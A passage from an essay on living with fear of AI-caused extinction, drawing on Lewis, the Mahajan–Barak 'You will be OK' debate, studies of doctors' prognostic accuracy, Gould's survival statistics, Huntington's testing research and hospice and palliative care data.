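Alexander ended by hoping that if a bomb is going to destroy us all, it will find us "doing sensible and human things" such as teaching and bathing the children. The words, which he did not attribute, come from the essay by the Christian writer C. S. Lewis that Soares also cited. Alexander left out "praying", the first item on Lewis's list.

In *On Living in an Atomic Age*, Lewis (1948) first told readers not to exaggerate how new their situation was. People had lived with yearly plague in London and with Viking raids, and his readers were already living with cancer, syphilis, air raids and motor accidents. Everyone they loved was already going to die before scientists invented the bomb, many of them unpleasantly, and the bomb only added one more way to die early. Lewis urged people to pull themselves together and get on with their lives, and wrote that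 bombs might break our bodies but "need not dominate our minds."

Lewis acknowledged that this did not answer the real worry, which was that the bomb, unlike cancer, might end civilization. He replied that civilization would end anyway, because the sun and all the other stars will run down. If nature is all there is, he argued, every story ends in a lifeless universe with nobody to remember it. He compared nature to a sinking ship. Passengers who know the ship will sink still care if the boiler may blow up today, but he thought they would be less frantic than passengers who had imagined it would arrive somewhere.

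Lewis then asked how a person could live with that knowledge. They could kill themselves, grab what pleasure they can, or defy the universe and live by human values to the end. He thought defiance was much the best option but that it fails too, because in a purely material universe human values are an accident with no more authority than anything else. He concluded that human beings are spirits from outside nature, so they should never put survival first, even the survival of the species, and should want it only if it can be had by "honourable and merciful means". He added that a determination to survive by any means is very likely to destroy a nation or a species. Yudkowsky also warned against abandoning ethics for the cause, though without appealing to God.

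Modern readers mostly use only the opening of Lewis's essay. The person who posted it on LessWrong for people worried about AI recommended the first three paragraphs and disowned the "supernaturalism towards the end". Hebrew Streams' *C.S. Lewis on Atom Bombs (and WW3?)*, which offers the essay to people afraid of a third world war, prints the same three paragraphs and links to the rest. But those paragraphs deal only with a person's own death. Lewis takes up the end of civilization in the fourth, and his answer to it relies on God. A commenter on LessWrong accepted his point about personal death but rejected the one about civilization, arguing that dying out thousands or millions of times sooner than necessary is a considerable loss even if the stars eventually burn out.

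Lewis's advice about conduct is sound even without the theology, because panicking doesn't make the bomb less likely and it spoils the time that is left. But he gives a secular reader no reason to think extinction matters less than it seems to.

### Gray's three terminal conditions

Gray is on the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that builds the community of people concerned with threats to humanity's survival. In 2026 he was one of several people Ozy Brennan interviewed for Asterisk magazine about staying calm while expecting superintelligence soon. Brennan quotes him in *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* as saying, "I was born with a terminal condition", by which he meant aging. He later developed multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord, and he counts AI as his third terminal condition. He doesn't worry much about his multiple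 sclerosis getting worse because he is "pretty sure the robots will kill me first". Earlier, he didn't worry much about old age because he expected multiple sclerosis to kill him first.

Each new threat relieves Gray of worry about a slower one. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a person who dies at 50 won't be frail at 80. But he has no faster threat to relieve his worry about AI, and his relief about the slower threats depends on his being right that an AI catastrophe is coming. If it doesn't come, he will still have multiple sclerosis, which usually disables people for decades rather than killing them quickly.

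Brennan took Gray to mean that people who expect AI to kill them face the oldest problem there is, and objected. According to an actuarial table, Brennan could expect to live another 47 years and would be "pretty upset" to get only five. The interviewees thought this naive, because nobody had ever promised Brennan those 47 years. A car accident, cancer or nuclear war could have killed Brennan at any time. They agreed that certain death in five years is worse than a 50% chance of missing out on the full 47, but thought Brennan had been coping with an uncertain lifespan all along and that AI made this problem significantly worse.

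How well the comparison works depends on the odds. Someone who expects to live another 47 years would lose 42 of them if they were certain to die in five. If the chance of dying then is 50%, the expected loss is 21 years, and if it is 10%, the expected loss is about four. Multiple sclerosis also shortens the average patient's life by several years, so a person whose P(doom) is 10% can reasonably regard their own risk from AI as something like a serious chronic illness. That description fits Gray much less well, because he is "pretty sure".

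It also assumes that people had accepted their own deaths before they heard about AI, and many in this community had not. A new parent says in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* that they had never strongly felt they would die at about 80. As a child they believed in an immortal soul, and later they believed technology would radically extend life. Only in the last few years had they come to feel that they would probably die, along with everyone else, so they also lost the comfort of knowing that the people and things they cared about would carry on.

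One of Brennan's readers made a similar objection about their work. This reader had problems to solve and a backlog of results to write up, and enjoyed thinking that people would remember the work. Ordinary death would leave it for others to use, but the prospect of a machine that will "just *eat* everything we've made" made the effort seem a bit pointless. Gray's comparison doesn't address this objection, because aging and multiple sclerosis kill one person at a time.

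### Whether the calm is real

Brennan called AI doom a "cozy catastrophe" because the people who worry about it wait for the end in wealth and relative peace, while people in past catastrophes starved or watched their children die. The Velcro City blog post *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* uses the phrase to criticize them. The science fiction writer Brian Aldiss had used it for stories whose hero has a pretty good time while everyone else dies. The blogger singles out the interviewees who recommend hot showers, escape rooms and good whiskey, and the one who would "prefer to die fighting", by which he means keeping his job as an operations manager. The blogger writes that they are "performing a fear they don't really feel", and that truly frightened people do uncomfortable things, like the residents who turn up at town hall meetings to stop data centers.

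One of Brennan's readers had a milder form of the same doubt. To this reader, the changes the interviewees had made to their lives seemed mundane for people who expected the world to end, and many had friends and colleagues who expected them to believe it. The reader also offered innocent explanations for the mundane changes. People may feel unable to behave strangely when nobody else does, drastic choices could turn out badly if the catastrophe never comes, and holidays and looking after children may, on reflection, be the best things there are.

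The charge of comfort is largely fair. The interviewees whom Velcro City quotes have comfortable lives, several have paid jobs in AI safety, and drinking good wine requires little sacrifice. But their comfort doesn't show that their fear is shallow. Finney was cheerful about a disease that was visibly paralyzing him, and no one thinks he doubted it was real. Yudkowsky's distaste for drama is a matter of temperament and is weak evidence of how afraid he is.

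Brennan had also looked for calm people, so the article left out the frightened ones. Two of the interviewees had written essays for frightened people. Duncan Sabien published *A Way To Be Okay* because he thought many in his circle were struggling with dread, and he believes that his way of coping is healthy and involves no self-deception. Gretta Duleba, who worked with him, addressed *Another Way to Be Okay* to people who are "pretty freaked out". Sabien could be wrong about whether he is deceiving himself, but both essays show that he and Duleba think others in their position lack calm and need it.

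Velcro City's test of doing what isn't comfortable is still reasonable, and some people pass it. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic and, as Merchant (2026) recounts in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, said publicly that almost everyone at the leading labs thinks there is a decent chance of AI killing everybody by the end of the decade. If Coxon was right, many frightened people have kept their jobs at those labs. It is hard to tell from outside whether they stayed because their fear is shallow, because they hope to do some good there, or for the salary. In any case, the strength of their fear is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is.

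### Acting on the prognosis

Finney's good spirits could not stop his nerve cells from dying. He did prolong his life by accepting a ventilator, which most patients refuse, but the machine already existed and he didn't need the rest of the world to agree to it. No one else's survival depended on whether he spent an afternoon programming or watching television. His attitude could therefore be judged by its effect on him and his family, and by that standard it was admirable.

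People who fear an AI catastrophe may be able to help prevent it, as doctors treat a disease, so their attitude also has to be judged by what it leads them to do. Calm may help someone work on the problem for 20 years without burning out. It may also persuade them that AI is just one more way to die and that someone else will deal with it. Another of Brennan's readers noticed that some interviewees said they had no control over the outcome yet spent all their working hours trying to change it. The reader objected that nobody works hard to stop a building from falling if they can't stop it. The interviewees presumably meant that each of them has very little influence, though many such people could have a lot together.

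Describing AI risk as a worse version of ordinary mortality hides this, because it likens AI, which companies could stop building, to aging, which nobody chose or can yet prevent. Even the ordinary dangers on Lewis's list could be reduced. London no longer has plague outbreaks, penicillin cures syphilis, and driving a mile is far safer than it was in 1948. No approved drug slowed Gray's own disease until the 1990s.

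## Reassurance or candour: the dispute over "You will be OK"

At the end of 2025, a student who feared AI catastrophe and a professor who works at an AI company publicly disagreed about what to tell frightened people. A former hospice worker joined in, comparing the professor's reassurance to keeping a prognosis from a patient. Medicine offers some evidence on both sides, because doctors have measured how accurately they predict death and what happens to healthy people who learn they will develop a fatal disease.

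### A student's essay and a professor's answer

In *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (Mahajan, 2025), posted on LessWrong on December 21, university student Parv Mahajan wrote that Anthropic's AI model Claude had gone from not understanding his homework to easily solving it over one semester. He had stopped going to lectures because he couldn't justify the time. For many months he had cried at the sight of a leaf or a building because he did not want the world that contained them to end. Part of him wished he could predict his 30s, "or at least whether I would have a 30s."

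Some readers replied in medical terms. An engineer in their 50s, with children in middle school, wrote that everyone had been given a terminal cancer diagnosis and was pretending there would be a tomorrow. Mahajan was less gloomy, and told one commenter that he felt pretty happy most days.

Boaz Barak, whose forum profile lists jobs on OpenAI's alignment team and at Harvard, told Mahajan in a comment that he was extremely likely to live to see his 30s and 40s, and probably even his 100s. Barak then wrote his own post, *You will be OK* (Barak, 2025), in which he declined to debate P(doom). A reader who had seen both later asked him to put a number on "extremely likely".

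Barak argued that societies should prepare for even unlikely catastrophes, but that individuals who can't influence a probability X of doom should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X, where their choices matter. Where they have some control, as with traffic accidents, they should take sensible precautions such as wearing a seat belt and then put the danger out of their mind. Lowering X is partly his job, but he included himself in this advice because he thought that worrying about it all the time would make him worse at it.

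The reasoning works well when X is small, but when X is large it leaves out the time before the catastrophe, which people still have to spend on something. Suppose someone is choosing between five enjoyable years and five years of grueling training whose benefits will come in 20 years. A 10% chance of dying before then reduces the expected benefits by a tenth, so the training may still be worthwhile, but at 90% it probably isn't. Barak wrote that individuals should spend most of their time not worrying as long as the probability is "bounded away from 1". Both probabilities meet that condition, but a person can plan as if the danger didn't exist only when the chance is 10%.

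Most of the early objections were to the title. One commenter pointed out that "You will be OK" is a claim of fact, while most of the post recommends an attitude, and that an attitude being useful doesn't make the claim true. On January 1, 2026, Barak added an explanation. He meant the title partly as a prediction that AI will most likely improve most people's lives as much as they have improved since before the industrial revolution, and partly as a working hypothesis that people should live by day to day, even though things might go catastrophically wrong. He conceded that a more accurate title would have said that he believed readers would "most likely" be OK and should usually act on that assumption, but he kept the short one.

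People can accept the working hypothesis without accepting the prediction. One commenter thought AI was more likely than not to kill everyone, but found that feeling this deeply made them much less effective at preventing it. Mahajan agreed that living in a state of constant emergency was very bad for people, though he thought they could take the danger to heart and still be productive and happy. Barak replied that he and Mahajan agreed, and that it was easier for him because he expected things to go well.

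### Hospice or nuclear war

The former hospice worker was not satisfied. In their experience, the patients most at peace were typically those who had "most radically accepted the inevitable". They read Mahajan's essay as healthy grieving, and thought that telling him the experts had everything under control was disingenuous and likely to lead to denial. They wrote that patients should hear the good and the bad about every treatment option before choosing one. They thought a person's P(doom) could likewise be a good reason to put family ahead of career for a while.

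Barak called the hospice analogy "very off the mark" because he did not think the probability of doom was high enough to justify it. He thought the risk of nuclear war was a closer comparison, since generations of Americans and Russians had lived with it and still gone about their lives. That comparison was also imperfect, because nuclear war either happens or it doesn't, and people who are spared are unaffected, whereas AI is already affecting people for good and ill.

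Barak gave his honest forecast, like a doctor who sincerely expects a patient to recover and says so. The accusation that he withheld a prognosis therefore holds only for someone who already thinks the outlook is terminal. The complaint about the title is fairer, because it changed "most likely" to "will". The peaceful patients really were dying. Their acceptance may have brought them peace, or people who were already calm and free of pain may have found it easier to accept death. Either way, they could not have saved themselves by refusing to accept it.

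Another commenter objected to the nuclear comparison on different grounds, arguing that preparation would have greatly improved the chances of survival. They claimed that even a full-scale war would leave most American food production intact, and that the country could cheaply build up two or three years of food stocks. Others doubted this, asking about nuclear winter and where farmers would get phosphate fertilizer. Barak replied that plans to build fallout shelters for most Americans had lost their funding in the 1970s. Perhaps people should have campaigned for the shelters, he wrote, but they were still wise not to live in fear. The commenter answered that governments had neglected recovery partly because so many people assumed that a nuclear war either wouldn't happen or would kill everyone.

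This history raises a problem for Barak's advice. If millions of people sensibly put a danger out of their minds, few of them will demand shelters. He did tell readers to hold governments and AI companies, including his own, to account, and a person can campaign against a danger without lying awake over it. But nobody in the thread had data on whether many people manage to do both.

Barak's job also affected how readers took his forecast. A young commenter compared him to someone on a hill telling villagers on the beach that they will be fine as a tsunami approaches. Barak accepted that he was comfortable, and that a tenured professor of 51 has less to fear from job market changes than a student does, but he wrote that his position gave him almost no protection against extinction. Another critic, who works at MIRI, complained that experts as eminent as Barak make wildly different predictions,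 so ordinary people can't simply trust the experts. Commenters also suspected that AI companies attract optimists, and one noted that LessWrong attracts people who worry.

### How far doctors' forecasts miss

Doctors' forecasts of death also vary with who makes them, and researchers can measure by how much. In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) studied patients who entered five hospice programs in Chicago during 130 days in 1996. As each patient entered, the researchers telephoned the referring doctor and asked how long the patient would live. The doctors were speaking to researchers, so they had no need to soften the answer. The researchers then checked the forecasts, made by 343 doctors for 468 patients, against the dates of death.

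Half of the patients died within 24 days. Christakis and Lamont counted a forecast as accurate if it was off by no more than about a third of the actual survival time. They found that 20% of forecasts were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. Even when they accepted anything from half to double the actual time, only 34% were accurate.

On average, the doctors predicted 5.3 times the actual survival. Patients who died very soon raise this average, since a forecast of two weeks for someone who dies in two days is seven times the actual survival. The typical error was smaller. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* gives the median forecast in the Chicago study as 77 days, about three times the median survival. Across 17 studies in that review, clinicians overestimated median survival in 13 comparisons and underestimated it in five. In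 one of the five, they predicted 25 days and patients lived 111.

In Chicago, experienced doctors made more accurate forecasts, but doctors who had known the patient longer made less accurate ones. Christakis and Lamont suggested getting a second opinion from an experienced doctor who was less attached to the patient. Such a person is harder to find for AI, because forecasters who know the technology well usually work in the industry or campaign about it, and everyone has a stake in the outcome.

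Julia Smith, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient of hers with advanced breast cancer who came into the hospital with stomach bleeding. Smith was optimistic that the bleeding was treatable and did not want to scare her, so she never asked whether the woman would want resuscitation. That night the woman went into shock, and staff put a breathing tube in her and moved her to intensive care. Her husband was devastated and angry that she had received such treatment. Smith had been sincere, so sincerity alone doesn't answer the hospice worker. A patient who will probably recover still needs to hear about the bad outcome if there is a decision to make about it.

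Doctors do better when they forecast a range. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005), cancer specialists considered each of 102 patients with incurable cancer and estimated how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. The patients' median survival was 12 months. The estimates were well calibrated. For example, about 10% of patients died sooner than the time 90% were expected to survive.

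### Gould's long tail

Stephen Jay Gould, an evolutionary biologist, learned in July 1982 that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer usually caused by asbestos. He asked his doctor for the best technical literature on it, and she tactfully told him that there was nothing worth reading. As soon as he could walk, he went to Harvard's medical library. Within an hour he learned that the disease was incurable and that median survival was eight months after discovery, and he sat stunned for about 15 minutes.

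*The Median Isn't the Message* (Gould, 1991) explains why he then cheered up. Suppose seven patients live for 2, 4, 6, 8, 14, 40 and 200 months. Their median survival is eight months, because three die sooner and three die later, but their mean survival is 39 months. A doctor who told them all to expect eight months would be right about one patient and wrong by 16 years about another. Survival times are often "right skewed" like this, because half of the patients die between diagnosis and the median, while the other half can live for years beyond it.

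Gould next asked which half he was likely to be in. He was young, his doctors had caught the disease fairly early, and he would get excellent treatment, so he concluded that he had a good chance of living longer than the median and perhaps of reaching the long tail. He also noted that the statistics described patients on conventional treatment, while he was joining a trial of an experimental one. He lived another 20 years and died in 2002 of a different cancer.

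Gould's reading of the statistics would have been sound even if he had died within the year. Only a few patients survived much longer than the median, and his reading didn't imply that any particular patient would be one of them. Gould also thought that a positive attitude helps cancer patients live longer, but most later studies have not found this effect.

He sympathized with his doctor, because most people would read the median as "I will probably be dead in eight months". But he was sure that knowing the numbers and how to interpret them had helped him. He also differed from the hospice worker on acceptance, finding it "a bit too trendy" to equate accepting death with dignity. He hoped to face the end calmly when it came, but until then he preferred to treat death as an enemy.

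Gould's point about skew applies to forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Someone whose median date is 2030 gives a 50% chance that it comes later, possibly decades later, since it can't arrive in the past but could be delayed indefinitely. His point about treatment applies too, because a forecast that assumes today's policies no longer holds if governments change them. But Gould took the most comfort from reasons to expect that he would outlive other patients, and human extinction would leave no survivors. Barak made a similar point when he told the critic from MIRI that he expected AI to turn out well or badly for nearly everyone together.

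### What a P(doom) can and cannot mean

The eight-month median survival for Gould's cancer summarized deaths that had already happened. A P(doom) of 20% can only express how confident a person is, because nobody has observed what happens to civilizations like ours after they build superintelligence. Someone who says 20% is as confident of catastrophe as they would be of drawing the one red ball from a bag of five.

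Numbers like this are still useful because they let people check whether their beliefs fit together. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone in that time if it came, can't consistently put the ten-year risk at 5%, because the two figures multiply to 25%. Such numbers can also help two people find out whether they disagree about how soon superintelligence will come or about how dangerous it would be.

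But nobody can check a P(doom) the way Christakis and Lamont checked the doctors' forecasts. In another commentary on their study, Colin Murray Parkes calculated that halving all the forecasts would have made them marginally more accurate. No one can say whether to halve or double an AI researcher's P(doom). Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, and another puts it at 90%. If humanity survives the decade, that would favor the first forecast by nine to one. This would be good evidence against the second forecast but wouldn't refute it, since things with a 10% chance do happen. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

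Forecasters can build a track record on nearer-term questions, such as when an AI system will pass a particular test. A good record is some reason to trust their views on the speed of progress, but a weaker reason to trust their views on whether superintelligence would be lethal.

A prognosis also assumes a course of treatment, so doctors can give one figure with chemotherapy and another without. A P(doom) usually includes a guess about whether companies and governments will act, so it could fall because enough people found it alarming. Two people who think the technology is equally dangerous may give very different numbers because one has more faith in governments.

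Barak's "most likely" and Mahajan's doubt about reaching his 30s are therefore the same kind of statement, and neither is as authoritative as an oncologist's forecast. One commenter told Barak that anyone who declines to discuss P(doom) should admit to very wide uncertainty, such as 10% to 90%, and that "you might be okay" would have been a more honest title. That title would also have been much less comforting. A range that wide leaves a student without a plan, because at 10% they should finish the degree and save for old age, while at 90% there is little reason to do either.

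### Huntington's disease: a test for healthy people

People who fear AI are mostly well, so they have more in common with healthy people in families with Huntington's disease than with hospice patients. Huntington's is an inherited illness that gradually destroys control over movement, thinking and mood. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and patients typically die 15 to 20 years later.

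Predictive testing began in 1986, when doctors had no treatment that slowed the disease. The first tests compared genetic markers among relatives and could only move a person's risk up or down from 50%. After researchers identified the gene in 1993, laboratories could look for the mutation directly. In *Proceed with care*, the Canadian testing program described the new results as having "almost complete certainty".

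Many feared that bad test results would drive healthy people to despair. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) examined this by following 135 people in the Canadian program for a year.

| Group | People | Change since before testing | Compared with the no-change group after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decreased risk | 58 | Less distress at every follow-up | Less depression, higher well-being |
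| Increased risk | 37 | No significant change at any single follow-up, but small declines in distress and depression over the year | Less depression, higher well-being |
| No change in risk | 40 | Lower well-being at every follow-up | — |

After a year, people who had received bad news were in better spirits than people who had received no news. This finding is only suggestive, because the differences at 12 months barely reached statistical significance and people were not randomly assigned to the groups. The group that received no news included people who had declined the test as well as people whose results were uninformative, and they may have differed from the others from the start. Everyone also had counseling, and a year is a short follow-up when symptoms may be decades away.

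Averages can also hide a few very bad outcomes. Almqvist and colleagues (1999) asked testing centers around the world how many people had killed themselves, attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital after receiving a result. Of 4,527 people tested, 5 had killed themselves, 21 had attempted suicide and 18 had been hospitalized, about 1% in total. All five who died already had signs of Huntington's, which may partly explain their deaths. *Incidence of completed suicide and suicide attempts in a global prospective study* (van Duijn, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) notes that people with the disease have a notably higher risk of suicide than the general population. But the results probably did some harm. Of the 13 people without symptoms who had such a crisis in the first year, 11 had received bad news. The centers may also have missed crises among people they had lost touch with.

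Almqvist and colleagues found no difference in the rate of crises between people who took the older test, which only revised their estimated risk, and people who took the definitive one. Hearing a probability was apparently no safer than hearing a near certainty.

Most people at risk of Huntington's never take the genetic test for it. Before the test existed, a majority told researchers that they would want it, but estimates of the share who have taken it range from under 5% to about 25%, depending on the country. Mandich, Lamp and colleagues (2017) report in *1993–2014* that 299 people applied to a clinic serving the Italian city of Genoa in those two decades. Nancy Wexler, a psychologist whose mother died of Huntington's, helped lead the search for the gene and announced in 2020 that she had the disease herself. *The Tiresias complex* (Wexler, 1992) is about testing for fatal diseases that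 doctors can't treat. She named it after the blind prophet of Greek tragedy, who laments how terrible it is to know the truth when knowing it does no good.

### With a result or without one

No one has run a comparable study on people worried about AI, so applying the findings from Huntington's families to them is an inference. Most people with a P(doom) seem closest to the no-change group. They know of a danger and have looked for an answer, but nobody can give them one. Mahajan, who wanted to know whether he would have a 30s, was like someone waiting for a test result. The critic from MIRI told Barak that uncertainty was "not a comfort" but "the heart of the problem". People worried about AI are worse off than the no-change group in one way, because new AI models keep arriving and each is like another ambiguous test result.

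People who are nearly certain of catastrophe may feel more like the increased-risk group, and some are strikingly calm. But the Huntington's patients got their results from a laboratory, whereas people who fear AI have to estimate the risk themselves. If certainty is easier to live with than doubt, frightened people have a motive to round their estimates up to 100% or down to zero, and they might feel relief either way. So a person's calm isn't evidence about AI, whether they have accepted doom or believe they will be OK. Barak's working hypothesis at least avoids this problem, since people can act on it without changing their estimate.

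Genetic counselors ask people whether they want to know before testing them, and accept that most don't, but people who warn about AI seldom ask. In a talk to first-year students, Mahajan showed graphs of AI progress and asked the students to extrapolate. They were silent when he stopped for questions, and he worried that he had scared them without offering many good solutions. A commenter on Barak's post had decided not to share their estimate of the likelihood of doom with most friends and relatives, especially unprompted, because some couldn't help and others would suffer.

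The case for telling people about AI is stronger, however. When Wexler wrote, people who learned they carried the Huntington's gene could plan their lives around it, but nobody could stop the disease. Mahajan's students can still vote, choose what to work on and refuse jobs at companies they think are dangerous.

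## A proposal for "civilizational hospice"

A commenter on LessWrong proposed hospice for all of humanity, on the premise that Yudkowsky is right and "We are doomed, along with everything we value, barring a miracle." The commenter wrote that they didn't know what they personally believed, and were taking Yudkowsky's view "seriously and literally" to work out what a person who held it should do.

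### What the commenter proposed

On this premise, civilization already had several terminal illnesses, and people had hoped that friendly AI would cure them, but AI turned out to be another one. The commenter concluded that people should stop looking for a cure and keep civilization as comfortable as possible by relieving suffering that exists now. Their example was giving to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for those that do the most good per dollar. Several of its top choices prevent malaria. Such giving had seemed minor compared with efforts to prevent human extinction. If those efforts can't work, the commenter argued, "preventing some malaria deaths is the most valuable thing I did this year."

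The proposal's more personal suggestions were to cancel cryonics subscriptions, which had given Hal Finney so much reassurance, and not to have children in the hope of grandchildren. It also advised against despair, arguing that if humanity is doomed now, it always was, and that many people who believed earlier predictions of doom still enjoyed their lives.

Patients normally enter hospice when they have about six months left. The commenter thought civilization should switch to hospice once delaying a lethal AI becomes intractable, and possibly sooner. The condition depends on delay because the commenter thought even one more year would be "worth a lot". It is a demanding condition, since a one-year delay would give about eight billion people another year of life each, far more than any malaria charity can offer. Yudkowsky's institute still wants governments to halt AI development, so it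 does not act as if the condition has been met.

The premise also weakens the case for malaria charities. A child who survives malaria might live another 60 years, but only ten if everyone dies in ten. Preventing malaria isn't really palliative care either. Someone who took the hospice model literally might pay for morphine for the many dying patients in poor countries who get none. Either donation would do good even if AI never killed anyone, which is an advantage when the forecast may be wrong.

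The commenter also concluded that it would be better for civilization to end some other way before AI could end it. This extreme conclusion follows only if survival is impossible. The premise allowed for a miracle, but a few lines later the commenter valued all work against extinction at zero. If the chance of survival is even 1%, then on average 80 million of the people alive today would survive, and anyone who hastened the end would throw away that chance. They would also make it impossible to find out that the forecast was wrong.

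### Rushkoff's death doulas

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff proposed a gentler version in *Embracing Apocalypse* (2026). He believes that crises including rising ocean temperatures, inequality, species extinction and technological disruption will cause civilization to collapse, though he isn't writing about AI in particular.

Rushkoff was about to fly to California to talk to activists about averting apocalypse when an elderly relative was hospitalized with pneumonia. He canceled the talk and sat with her in six-hour shifts. The antibiotics had failed and she was in a coma. At first he resented being there when he could have been working on solutions, but he came to think that keeping her company was the most substantial thing he had ever done for another person. He writes that the experience turned him from "an agent of change to an agent of care".

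He now wants people to act as "death doulas" for civilization. A death doula keeps a dying person company and comforts them. In practice this means getting to know the neighbors, checking on old people after extreme weather, and buying less.

Rushkoff expects some people to survive the end of the present society, and he wants people to be birth doulas too, for the more cooperative society that will replace it. He denies that he is hastening an ending, and thinks widespread care might even avert some of the catastrophes. The LessWrong commenter's hospice is for a civilization with no successor and no hope of recovery.

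The two also differ on whom to help. The commenter gives to malaria charities because the numbers are good, though the children saved are strangers. Rushkoff distrusts grand plans to save "a million hypothetical people tomorrow" and would rather look after the neighbor in front of him. He writes that without a guaranteed future, the results of our actions matter less than the actions themselves. That attitude suited the hospital room because the doctors had already tried antibiotics. If there had been an untried drug down the hall, holding her hand would not have been enough. Rushkoff does say he is grateful to activists, and that most people only watch the news and occasionally vote. If those people started caring for their neighbors, it would take very little away from efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

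### Who enters hospice, and who leaves it alive

When Rushkoff's father had cancer and was considering hospice, a visiting nurse told him that accepting it "doesn't mean you have to die." The nurse was right, since tens of thousands of people in the United States leave hospice alive each year.

*Hospice services* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes how the six-month limit works. Two doctors, one of them from the hospice, must certify the prognosis. Patients give up Medicare coverage for other care of the terminal illness but keep it for unrelated conditions. A hospice doctor must renew the certification after 90 days, again after another 90, and then every 60 days for as long as the patient lives. Patients can leave at any time and return later if they still qualify.

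Despite the six-month rule, most patients enroll very late. Of those who died in 2024, half had been in hospice for 19 days or less, and more than a quarter had enrolled only in the last week of life. MedPAC says this happens because some illnesses suddenly get worse, some doctors put off the conversation, and some patients want to try every treatment first. People may also delay hospice because they would have to give up treatment. Doctors don't agree on what "terminal" means. In *Attitude and Self Reported Practice Regarding Prognostication* (1998), a national survey of internists, doctors thought on average that a patient should have about 13 weeks to live to be considered terminally ill, but answers ranged from one week to 75.

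In 2024, 19.1% of hospice discharges were of living patients. This figure overstates how often the prognosis was wrong, because it includes people who moved away, changed hospices or resumed treatment. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences of Navigating the "Seesaw" of Hospice Live Discharge* (Wallace, Wladkowski and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of live discharges in 2022 at 224,900, and only a minority of these patients left because they were no longer terminally ill. Many of the others were still close to death. According to *Hospice Readmission, Hospitalization, and Hospital Death Among Patients Discharged Alive from Hospice*, 42% of patients discharged alive die within six months.

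Patients discharged from hospice after outliving their prognosis lose their nurses, social workers, medication and equipment, as *Hospice Care in the Era of AI* notes. For *Live Discharge From Hospice*, Utz, Clayton and Supiano (2020) interviewed patients, families and staff. Some families were excited, for instance when a patient got into a clinical trial, but more were frustrated at losing support they still needed. The extra time also strained relationships and left families unsure what to decide. Most said they would return to hospice once the patient had declined enough to qualify.

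The harm done by a wrong prognosis for civilization depends on why it was wrong. If AI was never going to kill everyone, people who gave up on prevention have lost little and may have saved many children from malaria. But if AI was lethal and people could have stopped it, giving up was fatal. A hospice patient whose tumor turns out to be treatable can go back to an oncologist because the hospital kept running. If everyone who works on AI risk went into hospice together, no one would be left to work on prevention or to renew the hospice certification every 60 days.

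### Palliative care alongside treatment

Medicare's payment rules make patients choose between hospice and treatment of the disease, but doctors can provide both at once. *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* (Temel, Greer et al., 2010) tested the combination in a randomized trial at Massachusetts General Hospital. The trial enrolled 151 patients who had been diagnosed within the previous eight weeks with lung cancer that had spread. At the time, such patients usually lived less than a year.

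All the patients received ordinary cancer treatment. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to also meet a palliative care doctor or nurse within three weeks, and then at least once a month until death. The visits dealt with symptoms, distress, the patient's goals and decisions about treatment.

| Outcome | Treatment plus early palliative care | Treatment alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life at 12 weeks (0 to 136, higher is better) | 98.0 | 91.5 |
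| Patients with symptoms of depression at 12 weeks | 16% | 38% |
| Patients with symptoms of anxiety at 12 weeks | 25% | 30% |
| Aggressive care at the end of life, among those who died | 33% | 54% |
| Median survival | 11.6 months | 8.9 months |

"Aggressive care" meant chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life, no hospice, or hospice only in the last three days. The difference in anxiety could easily have been due to chance. Antidepressants don't explain the difference in depression, since about 18% of patients in each group received new prescriptions for them.

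The longer survival made the trial famous, but it is the least certain of these results. Temel and colleagues designed the trial to measure quality of life, and Currow, Foley and colleagues (*The need for a re-evaluation of best supportive care studies reported to date*, 2011) called the survival result exciting but in need of confirmation. The trial also took place at a single hospital, and patients knew which group they were in, so the extra attention may have helped as much as the expertise.

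Later research also found improvements in quality of life, though usually smaller ones. In 2017, Cochrane's *Early palliative care for adults with advanced cancer* combined seven trials with 1,614 participants. Quality of life improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Depression didn't clearly differ between the groups. In the four trials with survival data, the death rate was 15% lower with early palliative care, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 28% higher. Cochrane had low confidence in the quality of life result and very low confidence in the depression and survival results. *Advances in End-of-Life Care in Canada* cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies that found an effect on quality of life about half as large as Cochrane's.

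*Timing Matters* (Creangă-Murariu, Froicu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 randomized trials and found meaningful benefits in 32, but longer survival in only a few. In one trial, ENABLE III, 63% of patients who started palliative care early were alive after a year, compared with 48% of those who started about three months later, according to *Individualized approach to palliative care integration*. But the difference in survival over the whole trial wasn't statistically significant. Early palliative care probably makes patients' lives somewhat better. There is no good evidence that it shortens their lives, and it is still unclear whether it lengthens them.

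Medicare has also tried relaxing its own rule. From 2016 to 2021, some patients who qualified for hospice could receive palliative care from a hospice while other doctors continued treating their disease. MedPAC reports that the 5,153 of these patients who had died by the end of 2021 received less aggressive care in their last month than similar patients outside the program. Medicare also spent 13% less on them, partly because more of them eventually chose hospice. Few patients and hospices took part, and participation wasn't randomized. Still, patients who were allowed to keep their treatment seem to have been more willing to give it up later.

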